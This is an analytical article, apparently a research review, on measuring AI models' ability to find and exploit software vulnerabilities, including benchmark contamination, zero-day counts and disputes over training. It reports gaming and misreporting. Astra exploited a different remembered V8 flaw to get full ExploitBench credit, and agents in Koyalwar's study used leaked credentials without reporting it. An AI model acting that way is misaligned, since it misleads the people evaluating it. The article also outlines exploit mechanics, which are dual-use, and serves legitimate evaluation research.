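Withholding the description of a flaw doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers about the flaw, and it makes the task harder for a model that remembers nothing. The fall in GPT-4's success rate from 87% to 7% without descriptions therefore measures how much the descriptions helped, and can't be used to estimate how much GPT-4 had memorised.

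### OpenAI's test with fresh flaws

OpenAI suspected contamination when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, whose V8 flaws are all public. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled another published V8 flaw and used that one to run its own code. ExploitBench checks what an exploit achieves but not which flaw it uses, so Astra got full credit.

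OpenAI then built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training cutoff. Both models did much worse on it.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, 20 flaws from June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |

In OpenAI's main table, Sol scores only 5.5% on the fresh flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the 300-turn limit in a footnote and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits, so 11.5% is the fairer figure.

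It would be natural to read Astra's 61-point drop as the share of its performance that came from memory. But the two tests differ in several other ways that would also lower the score:

- The older test gives partial credit for steps such as reading memory. OpenAI describes the results on fresh flaws as rates of running arbitrary code, which suggests that partial progress earns nothing.
- The new test includes official Chrome releases, while the older one uses the V8 engine without the rest of the browser.
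- The new test requires the model to exploit the specified flaw, so recalling a different one shouldn't count.
- Some of the fresh flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all, so the highest possible score is unknown.

The number of attempts may matter even more. On the older test, OpenAI combines a model's results from five attempts at each flaw. Twenty flaws that each count as solved or unsolved can only give multiples of 5%, so 39.0% is probably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance with every flaw and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is

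1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92.

If Astra instead exploited the same flaws every time, its score over five attempts would still be 39%. The score under the older rule could therefore be almost anywhere between 39% and 92%, even before allowing for partial credit.

Another OpenAI result suggests that strict scoring accounts for much of the drop. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which is just as strict but uses older, public flaws. ExploitGym has different targets, so it may be a coincidence that this score is similar to 39.0%, but it shows that Astra can score around 40% on a strict test even when the flaws aren't new.

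Memory doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol either. The lead grew from 21.5 points on old flaws to 27.5 on new ones, whereas it should have shrunk if Astra had pulled ahead mainly by memorising the old ones. However, Astra's perfect score on the older test may understate its lead there.

### What a control would look like

To separate memory from difficulty, a tester needs a reference model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. It can't remember any of them, so if it also does worse on the fresh flaws, they are probably harder. The tester then subtracts its drop from the new model's drop:

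memory effect ≈ (new model on old flaws − new model on fresh flaws) − (reference model on old flaws − reference model on fresh flaws).

For example, suppose a new model's score falls from 80% to 40% while the reference model's falls from 50% to 30%. If the harder tasks lower both scores by the same number of points, difficulty would account for about 20 points of the new model's 40-point drop and memory for the other 20.

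Sol is a poor reference model because it is recent enough to have been trained on descriptions of many of the older flaws. A model old enough to have been trained on none of them would probably score close to zero on both sets, so there would be nothing to subtract.

A tester could avoid this problem by keeping the same model and changing the target, for example by rebuilding a published flaw in a private program with different names and layout but the same defences. The flaw stays the same, so the tester doesn't have to guess whether two flaws are equally hard. If the model exploits the original but fails on the copy, it was probably relying on memory. Wang and colleagues used the same logic when they repeated ExploitGym tasks with the defences switched on.

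### Unknown flaws and new chains

During the test with fresh flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploit chains. These zero-days are better evidence of originality than the 39.0% score, because nobody had published anything about them that could have been in Astra's training data or search results. OpenAI says it is reporting both to the maintainers, who still need to confirm them. It hasn't said what kind of flaws they are.

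OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser using previously unknown flaws. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had chained together flaws to run code outside the browser's sandbox, but the experts discovered that their build lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version.

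This chain was new at least in that it used previously unknown flaws. It is harder to tell how original the technique was, because Astra had web access and could have read about other people's methods, and OpenAI is withholding the details while the flaws may remain unfixed. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" rating is to carry out "novel strategies" against well-protected targets, but the published results cover unknown flaws and working exploits and don't establish a new class of attack.

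### Private labs and accidental successes

Private targets also let testers compare models from different companies on unfamiliar material. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results on 100 private "labs", which are vulnerable websites and web services based on its operator's own security research. The models get no source code and no hints. Each lab has four stages, from the first break-in to the end of the attack, and a model must prove all four to solve the lab. All the models use the same harness and can retry a lab once.

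As of November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of the 100 labs, and Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had each solved 21. Opus 5 often got partway through other labs. It proved 178 of the 400 stages, 90 of them in labs it couldn't complete.

The leading score may understate what models can do. BB Arena left 11 of its 31 configurations out of the ranking because safety refusals had stopped them in more than 10 labs, and GPT-6 Astra is not among the ranked models. Completing four stages without source code is also hard in itself, so the low scores don't prove that memory inflates results on other tests.

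Readers also have to take the operator's word that the labs are private and a fair sample of real flaws. BB Arena sells similar labs as training material for AI models. It says models can't have trained on the test labs, but a model trained on its other labs might still have an advantage.

Even a private test can credit an agent with an exploit it didn't carry out. Suppose a test hides a secret string behind a login page with a flaw, but the test's builder accidentally leaves the administrator's password in a public file. An agent that finds the file can log in and read the string without exploiting the flaw. If the test checks only for the string, it still records an exploit. Real attackers use leaked passwords too, so the agent has shown some skill, but not that it can exploit the flaw.

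Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, writes that models in Koyalwar's study of 54 vulnerable websites sometimes got in through exposed credentials or leftovers from the test set-up, and often failed to notice or report that they had taken an unintended route. Traditional scoring would have counted these runs as successful exploits.

The scoring program can also be at fault. Daniel Kang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes repairs to CVE-Bench, a test built on published flaws in web applications. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and another had left the administrator's page open to anyone. Kang also closed a shortcut in nine tasks by requiring agents to extract data from a particular part of the database. The repairs lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

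BB Arena checks each stage in two ways. Its verifier must detect the required action, and the agent's record must contain a proof unique to that copy of the lab, so an answer remembered from an earlier run would fail.

Xiao and colleagues used a different check when they tested Claude models on 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. An exploit had to read a random secret on the vulnerable version and fail to read it on the patched one. A leaked password would work on both versions, so it would fail this check. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that passed.

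## Finding unknown flaws in real software

Tests built on published flaws can be scored against known answers, because someone has already found each flaw and usually fixed it. Searches for unknown flaws resemble real attacks more closely, but their results are harder to check. Nobody knows how many flaws a program still contains, and the people best placed to judge a finding are the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers with little time.

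### How a search proceeds

Suppose nobody has noticed the flaw in the photo viewer yet. A search led by a model would go roughly like this:

1. Choose the code. The viewer has too much code to examine every line equally, so the model, or the person running it, starts with the parts that open files from strangers. An attacker can control what goes into those parts.
2. Form a hypothesis. The model reads the instruction that copies captions into memory and suspects that nothing checks their length.
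3. Test it. The model builds a photo with a very long caption and opens it in a copy of the viewer. If nothing happens, it changes the photo or drops the idea.
4. Confirm the result. A person or another agent repeats the crash on a clean copy and considers whether an attacker could cause it in ordinary use.
5. Remove duplicates. Another agent may have crashed the viewer with a long title. If titles and captions pass through the same faulty instruction, one fix cures both and they count as one flaw.
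6. Report the flaw. The finder writes privately to the maintainers, ideally with the test photo and a proposed fix.

Software can take over much of this work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a harness that maps a program's code, sends agents to scan it, sorts their findings and writes reports. People often still confirm the findings. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), a scheme OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers review the findings before maintainers see them.

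By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix appears, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. Readers therefore can't check most recent findings. As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). A hash is a short code computed from the finding's details, and anyone can recompute it once those details are public. A match proves that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding after publishing the hash, though the flaw could still turn out not to be real.

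### What a count of findings depends on

More money buys more findings. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model has the same chance, p, of finding each one in a single pass over the code. After n independent passes, it should have found about

100 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. A new model with a 10% chance of finding each flaw in a pass finds about 10 in one pass. An older model with a 5% chance finds about 5 in one pass, but about 40 in ten independent passes. Comparing only the totals could therefore make the older model look four times as good. Real passes aren't independent, since a model tends to find the same easy flaws again, but a bigger search will still usually find more.

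The number of *serious* flaws also depends on who rates them. A model may rate the photo viewer's flaw as critical because a caption can overwrite memory. The maintainer may rate the same flaw as low, knowing that the faulty code runs only with a setting that hardly anyone uses.

Such disagreements over severity are common. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Security experts, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of them. Anthropic reports that they judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Maintainers seem to be even stricter. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers' figure may be too high, because they typically record a severity when they publish an advisory, and they are less likely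 to publish one for a flaw they consider trivial.

### Mozilla and the Glasswing partners

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Mythos models so they can look for flaws in important software. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so its findings are direct evidence of how well a model can find flaws without specialised security training.

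Some of the best evidence comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, because it both ran the search and had to decide what to fix. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 previously unreported vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it didn't find any entirely new class of flaw.

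The tenfold increase is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws, because Anthropic doesn't state how much Mozilla searched with each model. Ten times the effort could produce a large increase by itself.

Anthropic says that about 50 other partners had together found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by late May. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the false-alarm rate was lower than human testers'. But the partners searched mostly their own software, and outsiders can't inspect flaws that a company finds and fixes privately.

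Public records provide some support. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations published in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times the baseline in May. All 21 organisations had used Mythos Preview, and the rise coincided with its release.

The change that spring may have been due as much to the amount of searching as to the model. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Testing this would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

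### From candidate to fix

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's scans of open-source software more closely because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models up to November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
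| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings straight to maintainers without the firms' review. Some of these maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic warns that the 3,225 may include false alarms. The other 1,862 reported findings came through the firms, which had judged 6,009 findings to be real. Some of the confirmed findings that weren't reported will be duplicates, but Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many others.

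Maintainers have patched 1.7% of the candidates, or 12% of the findings that Anthropic reported to them. The second figure better reflects how maintainers respond, since they can't act on a report they never received. It is likely to rise because many maintainers have had little time to respond. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted about 2,300 findings that Anthropic had listed as reported or fixed, so more than half of the 5,087 reports appeared on the public list after that.

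Garrity, the project's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at only 217. Cornelißen compared the two sets of figures and found that both 217 and the larger total of 629 are correct. Anthropic's list marks 217 findings as "fixed", while the larger total includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws are gone.

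VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because Anthropic has since marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. But a duplicate here is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so it can still be a real flaw, although it inflates the count. Duplicates make up 4.4% of all candidates, as VulnCheck reports, but about 23% of the 7,349 findings on the public list. If they are as common among the other candidates, the total of 37,966 considerably overstates the number of distinct flaws.

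A more serious limitation is that the 94.2% covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic tells them to prioritise the most serious candidates, so the rate may be higher or lower among the rest. The figure also includes real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code is hard to reach.

VulnCheck found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found evidence of attackers using only two of the flaws. That low number is somewhat reassuring about harm so far, but it is a poor measure of how useful the flaws would have been to an attacker, because Anthropic told the maintainers first and kept the details secret.

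Checking each finding before reporting it seems to increase the share that gets fixed, at least on a small scale. Cornelißen's AI-assisted search checks every finding and supplies evidence that the maintainer can follow. He reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects.

### curl

The strongest evidence against a large jump in models' ability to find unknown flaws comes from curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. Curl is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. When Mythos Preview examined curl, it produced five "confirmed" findings. After hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability.

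Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the set-up with Mythos found better or more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. He had noticed an improvement in AI-assisted reports before Anthropic announced Mythos. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes years of worthless AI-written reports, followed by "high quality chaos" around March 2026. The timing suggests models already in public use were getting good at finding flaws.

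Epoch AI draws a stronger conclusion, that earlier tools had apparently found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That may be true, but SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 more flaws, four of medium and 14 of low severity, including one that had been there for 25 years. The single Mythos scan missed these, but a longer search with the same model might have done better, so curl is stronger evidence about that scan than about the model's limits.

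A later round went little better. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and sends them reports that no human has reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, VulnCheck counts 19 that the project decided were not vulnerabilities, six that it accepted as low severity and nine that it hadn't yet assessed.

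A rejected report can still describe a genuine bug. If the photo viewer shows a caption upside down, that is a bug, but nobody can use that bug to break in. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the project joined because such reports help improve curl, but he calls the severity of the findings trivial and is thinking about leaving. Many of the findings were problems that no user had ever run into.

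This evidence is in some tension with Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview judges severity better than earlier models, though the model may have improved and still overrate the severity of most flaws it finds.

### AISLE and the missing haystack

The security startup AISLE argues more generally against a jump. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Anthropic had presented many of Mythos Preview's findings as subtle, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If a small, cheap model can recognise such flaws, finding them may not require a frontier model.

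The significance of AISLE's result depends on how much code it gave its models. Epoch AI's summary doesn't say whether the models had to search entire projects or received only the relevant part. If AISLE isolated the faulty code for them, the result would show that small models can understand the flaws, but not whether they can find them in an entire project.

A model can find most of the flaws in a program and still give mostly false warnings. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (short blocks of code that each do one job), and ten are faulty. A small model examines each function separately, catches nine of the ten flaws, and raises a false alarm on 15% of the harmless functions, which was the lowest false-alarm rate of any general-purpose model in the test by Dahiya and colleagues. The model would flag about 1,500 harmless functions along with the nine faulty ones, so fewer than 1% of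 its warnings would be correct. A test that included only the faulty functions would record a success rate of 90%.

As a control, AISLE could also show each model the same function after the fix. A model that had recognised the flaw should no longer report it. Even then, the test wouldn't cover flaws that arise from two distant parts of a program, each of which looks harmless alone.

The argument still has some value even though it relies on isolated code, because a defender can split a program into pieces and have a cheap model read all of them. But a person or another system must then sort the real flaws from the false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can check a possible flaw by trying to exploit it. Asking a model to recognise a flaw in a short extract doesn't test that skill.

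Searches of real code are better evidence that older general-purpose models could find unknown flaws. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a zero-day in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code with OpenAI's o3, without any tools or harness. Heelan had chosen that part of the kernel himself and was already auditing it, which greatly narrowed the search. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had found five Linux kernel flaws, one of them present since 2003, using Claude Code, the company's ordinary coding agent.

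### Anthropic's Firefox exploit test

The evidence for a jump is stronger for exploitation than for discovery, but one of Anthropic's best-known results should be read cautiously. When it announced Mythos Preview, the company published a test in which the model had to exploit Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found, so the test measured only exploitation. The test environment imitated Firefox but lacked some of the browser's defences.

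Mythos Preview got its own code running in 72.4% of cases, but nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. Without those two flaws, the success rate fell below 5%.

Mythos Preview's 72.4% result is meaningful because an attacker needs only one way in, and picking out the most exploitable flaws is part of an attacker's work. But 72.4% is not the share of Firefox flaws that the model can exploit, and the test can't show whether it would have done nearly as well with a different collection of flaws.

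The later Firefox test by Xiao and colleagues is more informative, because Mythos Preview's eight exploits there show that its ability doesn't depend on two lucky finds. Anthropic also says the model wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser and operating system sandboxes.

### GPT-6 Cyber in Firefox and Linux

The main evidence from a security-specialised model concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, the version of GPT-6 Astra with extra security training. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had already found two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could chain to escape the browser's sandbox. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that Google fixed the problem and gave it a CVE number, which confirms it was real.

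OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity. The maintainer's rating makes this result much more reliable than a count based on the model's own assessment. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* that several generations of frontier models had already helped harden the browser. According to one press account, Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of the flaws. OpenAI also says the model showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than previously reported.

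GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox and Mythos Preview found 271, but these counts don't show which model is better. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws Mythos Preview found when GPT-6 Cyber began, so those that remained were probably harder to find. The 271 may also include minor flaws. Measuring what security training added would require testing Astra on the same version of Firefox, with the same budget, as GPT-6 Cyber.

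In OpenAI's larger Linux experiment, agents searched a development version of the kernel from mid-October 2026. They reported 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them, and wrote 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI grouped the exploits by the proposed fix that would stop them, which left 948 distinct cases. Each lets an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, so these exploits are most useful as the second part of a longer attack.

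Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws exploited by the GPT-6 Cyber agents, or 62%, were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same system. This fivefold gap isn't a measure of how much better GPT-6 Cyber is at discovery, because a model that found just as many flaws but was worse at exploiting them would also have a lower total.

OpenAI estimates that using the model for the whole run cost about $1.21 million. That is about $1,300 for each flaw the model exploited, or $2,100 for each exploited flaw that was previously unknown. These figures exclude the researchers' salaries and the maintainers' time.

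Kernel maintainers have confirmed only a small part of this work so far. OpenAI has sent them 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber to Detect and Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. After ten days and a further manual check, the main version of Linux had fixes for 61 flaws, and another 43 fixes were waiting to be added. If all of these came from the 304, maintainers had accepted fixes for about a third of the critical findings, which is quick compared with Anthropic's scans. For most of the 948, the only evidence is still OpenAI's own tests. Those tests are stronger evidence than a written report, since a false alarm is unlikely to produce a working exploit, but outsiders can't repeat them while the details are secret.

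Supplying a fix with each report saves maintainers work, though they don't always want the fix. OpenAI's page about its support for open-source software lists 858 issues in 41 projects and 263 patches for them, of which maintainers had accepted 143 (54%). ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that kernel fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

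## Attack ability without security training

Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, yet Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model for this kind of work. If general training was enough, every developer who makes a model better at programming also makes it better at attacks, and leaving security out of the later training won't prevent this. Testing that idea requires distinguishing the three ways people use the phrase "not trained on security".

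### Three meanings of "not trained on security"

In the strictest sense, a model without security training was trained on no security material, such as vulnerability notices, exploit code or accounts of break-ins, even in pretraining. If it could still attack software, the skill would have to come from ordinary programming and reasoning.

More often, "without security training" means that a model's pretraining data included security text but the model had no targeted training afterwards, such as fine-tuning on recorded attacks or rewards for working exploits.

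"Attack ability without security training" can also describe a model whose developer tried to remove the security knowledge it had learned. Such a model may still be able to work out an attack if it understands the software involved.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Even if Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no targeted security training, the model may have learned a great deal from published exploits.

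### What developers disclose about their data

Developers describe their pretraining data only in general terms, so it is hard to establish that any leading model saw no security material in pretraining. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company trained the model on a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, describes that model's data in the same way. Anthropic also says it filtered the data, for example by removing duplicates and classifying texts. Readers can't tell from this description which subjects, if any, the filters removed.

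The public internet contains a lot of security material. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected accounts of how people had solved capture-the-flag tasks. After they removed accounts that were too short or had no verifiable answer, 6,188 remained, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions. Anthropic's web crawler avoids password-protected pages and follows site owners' crawling instructions, but accounts like these are public. A model trained on a broad sample of the web has probably processed many of them, unless its developer deliberately removed them.

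A model's output sometimes shows that its training data included security material. When GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the V8 flaw it had been given, it recalled a published one, so its training data almost certainly included material about V8 flaws.

It is also unclear which training texts a developer would have to remove. A manual for the C programming language may include a warning that copying text into too small a space corrupts memory, and the note attached to a bug fix may read "check the caption length first". Both are ordinary programming texts that teach something about buffer overflows. Removing all such texts would also remove much of what a model needs to write good C.

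Synthetic data makes the question harder still, because training on text written by a model with strong security skills might transfer some of those skills, even if nobody chose the text for that purpose.

### How programming skill could become attack skill

A programmer who never works on security still has to read unfamiliar code, keep track of what a program is doing, test guesses by running it, and carry on after a failure. An attacker uses the same skills for a different purpose, such as finding a photo that will crash an image viewer rather than working out why a customer's photo crashed it.

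Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that the project has since fixed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they gave the model the program's source code, a copy it could run, and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability.

The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for handling internet traffic. When one computer sends data to another, it numbers the bytes. The receiver reports which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. A careful reader could notice the missing check, but it was usually harmless on its own.

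To see why it mattered, the model had to track the program's state. It found that a single report could delete the only gap on the list and then make the program attach a new gap to the one it had just deleted. For this to happen, the start of the reported range had to be both below one number and above another that was at least as large. Ordinary numbers can't meet both conditions, but the byte numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The code decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way around, which works only if they are close together. When the start was about halfway around from the others, both comparisons came out true and the computer crashed.

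A good systems programmer could follow every step without security training. But security writing describes many bugs caused by numbers that wrap around, so the model may have recognised a familiar pattern. The example makes it plausible that programming skill was enough, but can't prove it.

Debugging matters most in exploitation. GPT-5.4 turned a crash in V8 into code execution by changing the input and checking the result, much as a programmer fixes a bug. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also adds debugging code or uses a debugger when necessary.

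Attacks also fail for reasons that have little to do with security. Many of the mistakes Koyalwar found in failed attacks would make an ordinary programming task fail too.

Giving up early may now limit the best models less than one might expect. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on ExploitBench with a harness that prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. Its average rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 capabilities, so stopping early explains little of what it missed.

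Small general improvements can also produce a sudden jump in attack ability. If an exploit has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, with no second tries, the chance of completing it is

0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.01.

If general training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance becomes

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If the model became only somewhat more reliable at each step, it would go from almost never writing a working exploit to writing one about a third of the time.

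### Anthropic's explanation and its rival

In Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model to have its attack abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws.

Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview and earlier models look for crashes from about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, and graded the worst crash each time on five tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two and a handful in the next two. It also reached the top tier, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs. Minor crashes roughly doubled, while complete takeovers went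 from zero to ten, as one would expect if each step of an attack had become more reliable.

The technology newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own, as worded by Carlini and colleagues. A developer could include some security exercises among thousands of programming tasks, perhaps to teach a model to find and fix flaws, and still say it hadn't explicitly trained the model to write browser exploits. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but its statement doesn't rule it out.

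The rival explanation is that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview to attack software, through reinforcement learning. This is speculation by outsiders, but it is plausible. Security work suits reinforcement learning well, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had much of what it needed, including agents that write and run code and isolated environments for security tests. The method requires a model that succeeds at least sometimes, and Anthropic's models were good enough at programming to do that.

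People who favour this explanation also point to the uneven gains. Mythos Preview improved more at security than at most other tasks, and a sharp rise in one skill often follows training on that skill, while more pretraining usually improves many skills a little. But the calculation with 20 steps weakens this argument, because a modest general gain can sharply raise success at long exploits. If that happened, other tasks with many dependent steps, such as building a large program from scratch, should show similar jumps.

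Anthropic's claim about the model's training deserves more trust than its claim that general improvements caused the attack ability. Unlike outsiders, Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, but even Anthropic would need an experiment to be sure of the cause.

Anthropic could best help settle the dispute through disclosure by listing its reinforcement learning tasks and the share of training that rewarded the model for finding a flaw, causing a crash or completing an exploit. If that share was zero, the rival explanation is wrong. If it was small but above zero, both sides could be partly right, and scores from checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, would be the next evidence to examine. A jump in exploitation scores before the security tasks began would support Anthropic, while a jump soon after they began would support its critics. An even better test would be to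 repeat the later training on the same pretrained model without the security tasks.

Some of these checkpoints evidently exist, since Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Mythos Preview therefore gained much of its cyber ability late in training. Developers usually do reinforcement learning at that stage, but we can't tell from the timing whether the tasks were about security or programming in general.

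### Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 is a better test of Anthropic's account because the company makes a more specific claim about it. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cybersecurity skill the model has probably comes from general improvements.

The table compares it with three other models. The "open-source search" is a newer version of the test with crashes from many starting points, and uses about 830 starting points in 228 projects. The model receives a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be. In the Firefox test, each model made 250 attempts to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found.

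| Model | ExploitBench: capabilities reached | ExploitBench: complete exploits | Open-source search: any success | Open-source search: complete control | Firefox test: complete exploits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 | 38.5% | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 99 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 | 80% | 13 | 221 |

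Anthropic switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so refusals should explain little of the difference in results. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8, which was released only two months earlier. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, a developer can greatly increase a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities without aiming to.

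Some of the increase may come from Opus 5's training data rather than better reasoning. Its knowledge extends to May 2026, by which time Anthropic had published detailed accounts of Mythos Preview's abilities and methods, and the flaws in the Firefox test had been patched. The open-source search is less exposed to this problem because the model has to find flaws in fully patched programs. The share of starting points with some success still rose there, from 38.5% to 79.4%.

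The comparison with Mythos 5 supports Anthropic's account less well. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many general tests and beats it on some. Opus 5 made a piece of code for training language models run about 14 times as fast, compared with about 8 times for Mythos 5, though Mythos 5 did better at building a compiler. If general ability alone explained attack ability, the two models should be about equally good at attacks. They were almost equal at finding flaws in the open-source search, but Mythos 5 gained complete control of 13 targets, compared with four for Opus 5.

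Mythos 5 may have had training that Opus 5 lacked, or it may have an advantage, such as greater size, that matters more in long exploits than in ordinary tests. General tests may also be too coarse to detect the skills that exploits need. Whichever explanation is right, a general score predicts whether a model can find a flaw better than it predicts whether the model can finish the exploit.

### Security scores and general scores

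Attack ability and general ability rise together across models. This is weak evidence that attack ability comes from general ability, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two abilities would rise together.

It is more informative to look for models whose security scores are unusual *given* their general scores. A researcher could fit a line through the results of many models:

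security score ≈ a + b × general score.

If security skill is just a by-product of general skill, most models should be close to the line. A model with extra security training should be above it, and a model whose developer suppressed the skill should be below it.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. The trend is a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Epoch built the index with a modified version of the method it uses for its general index of AI capability, which can compare models that didn't all take the same tests.

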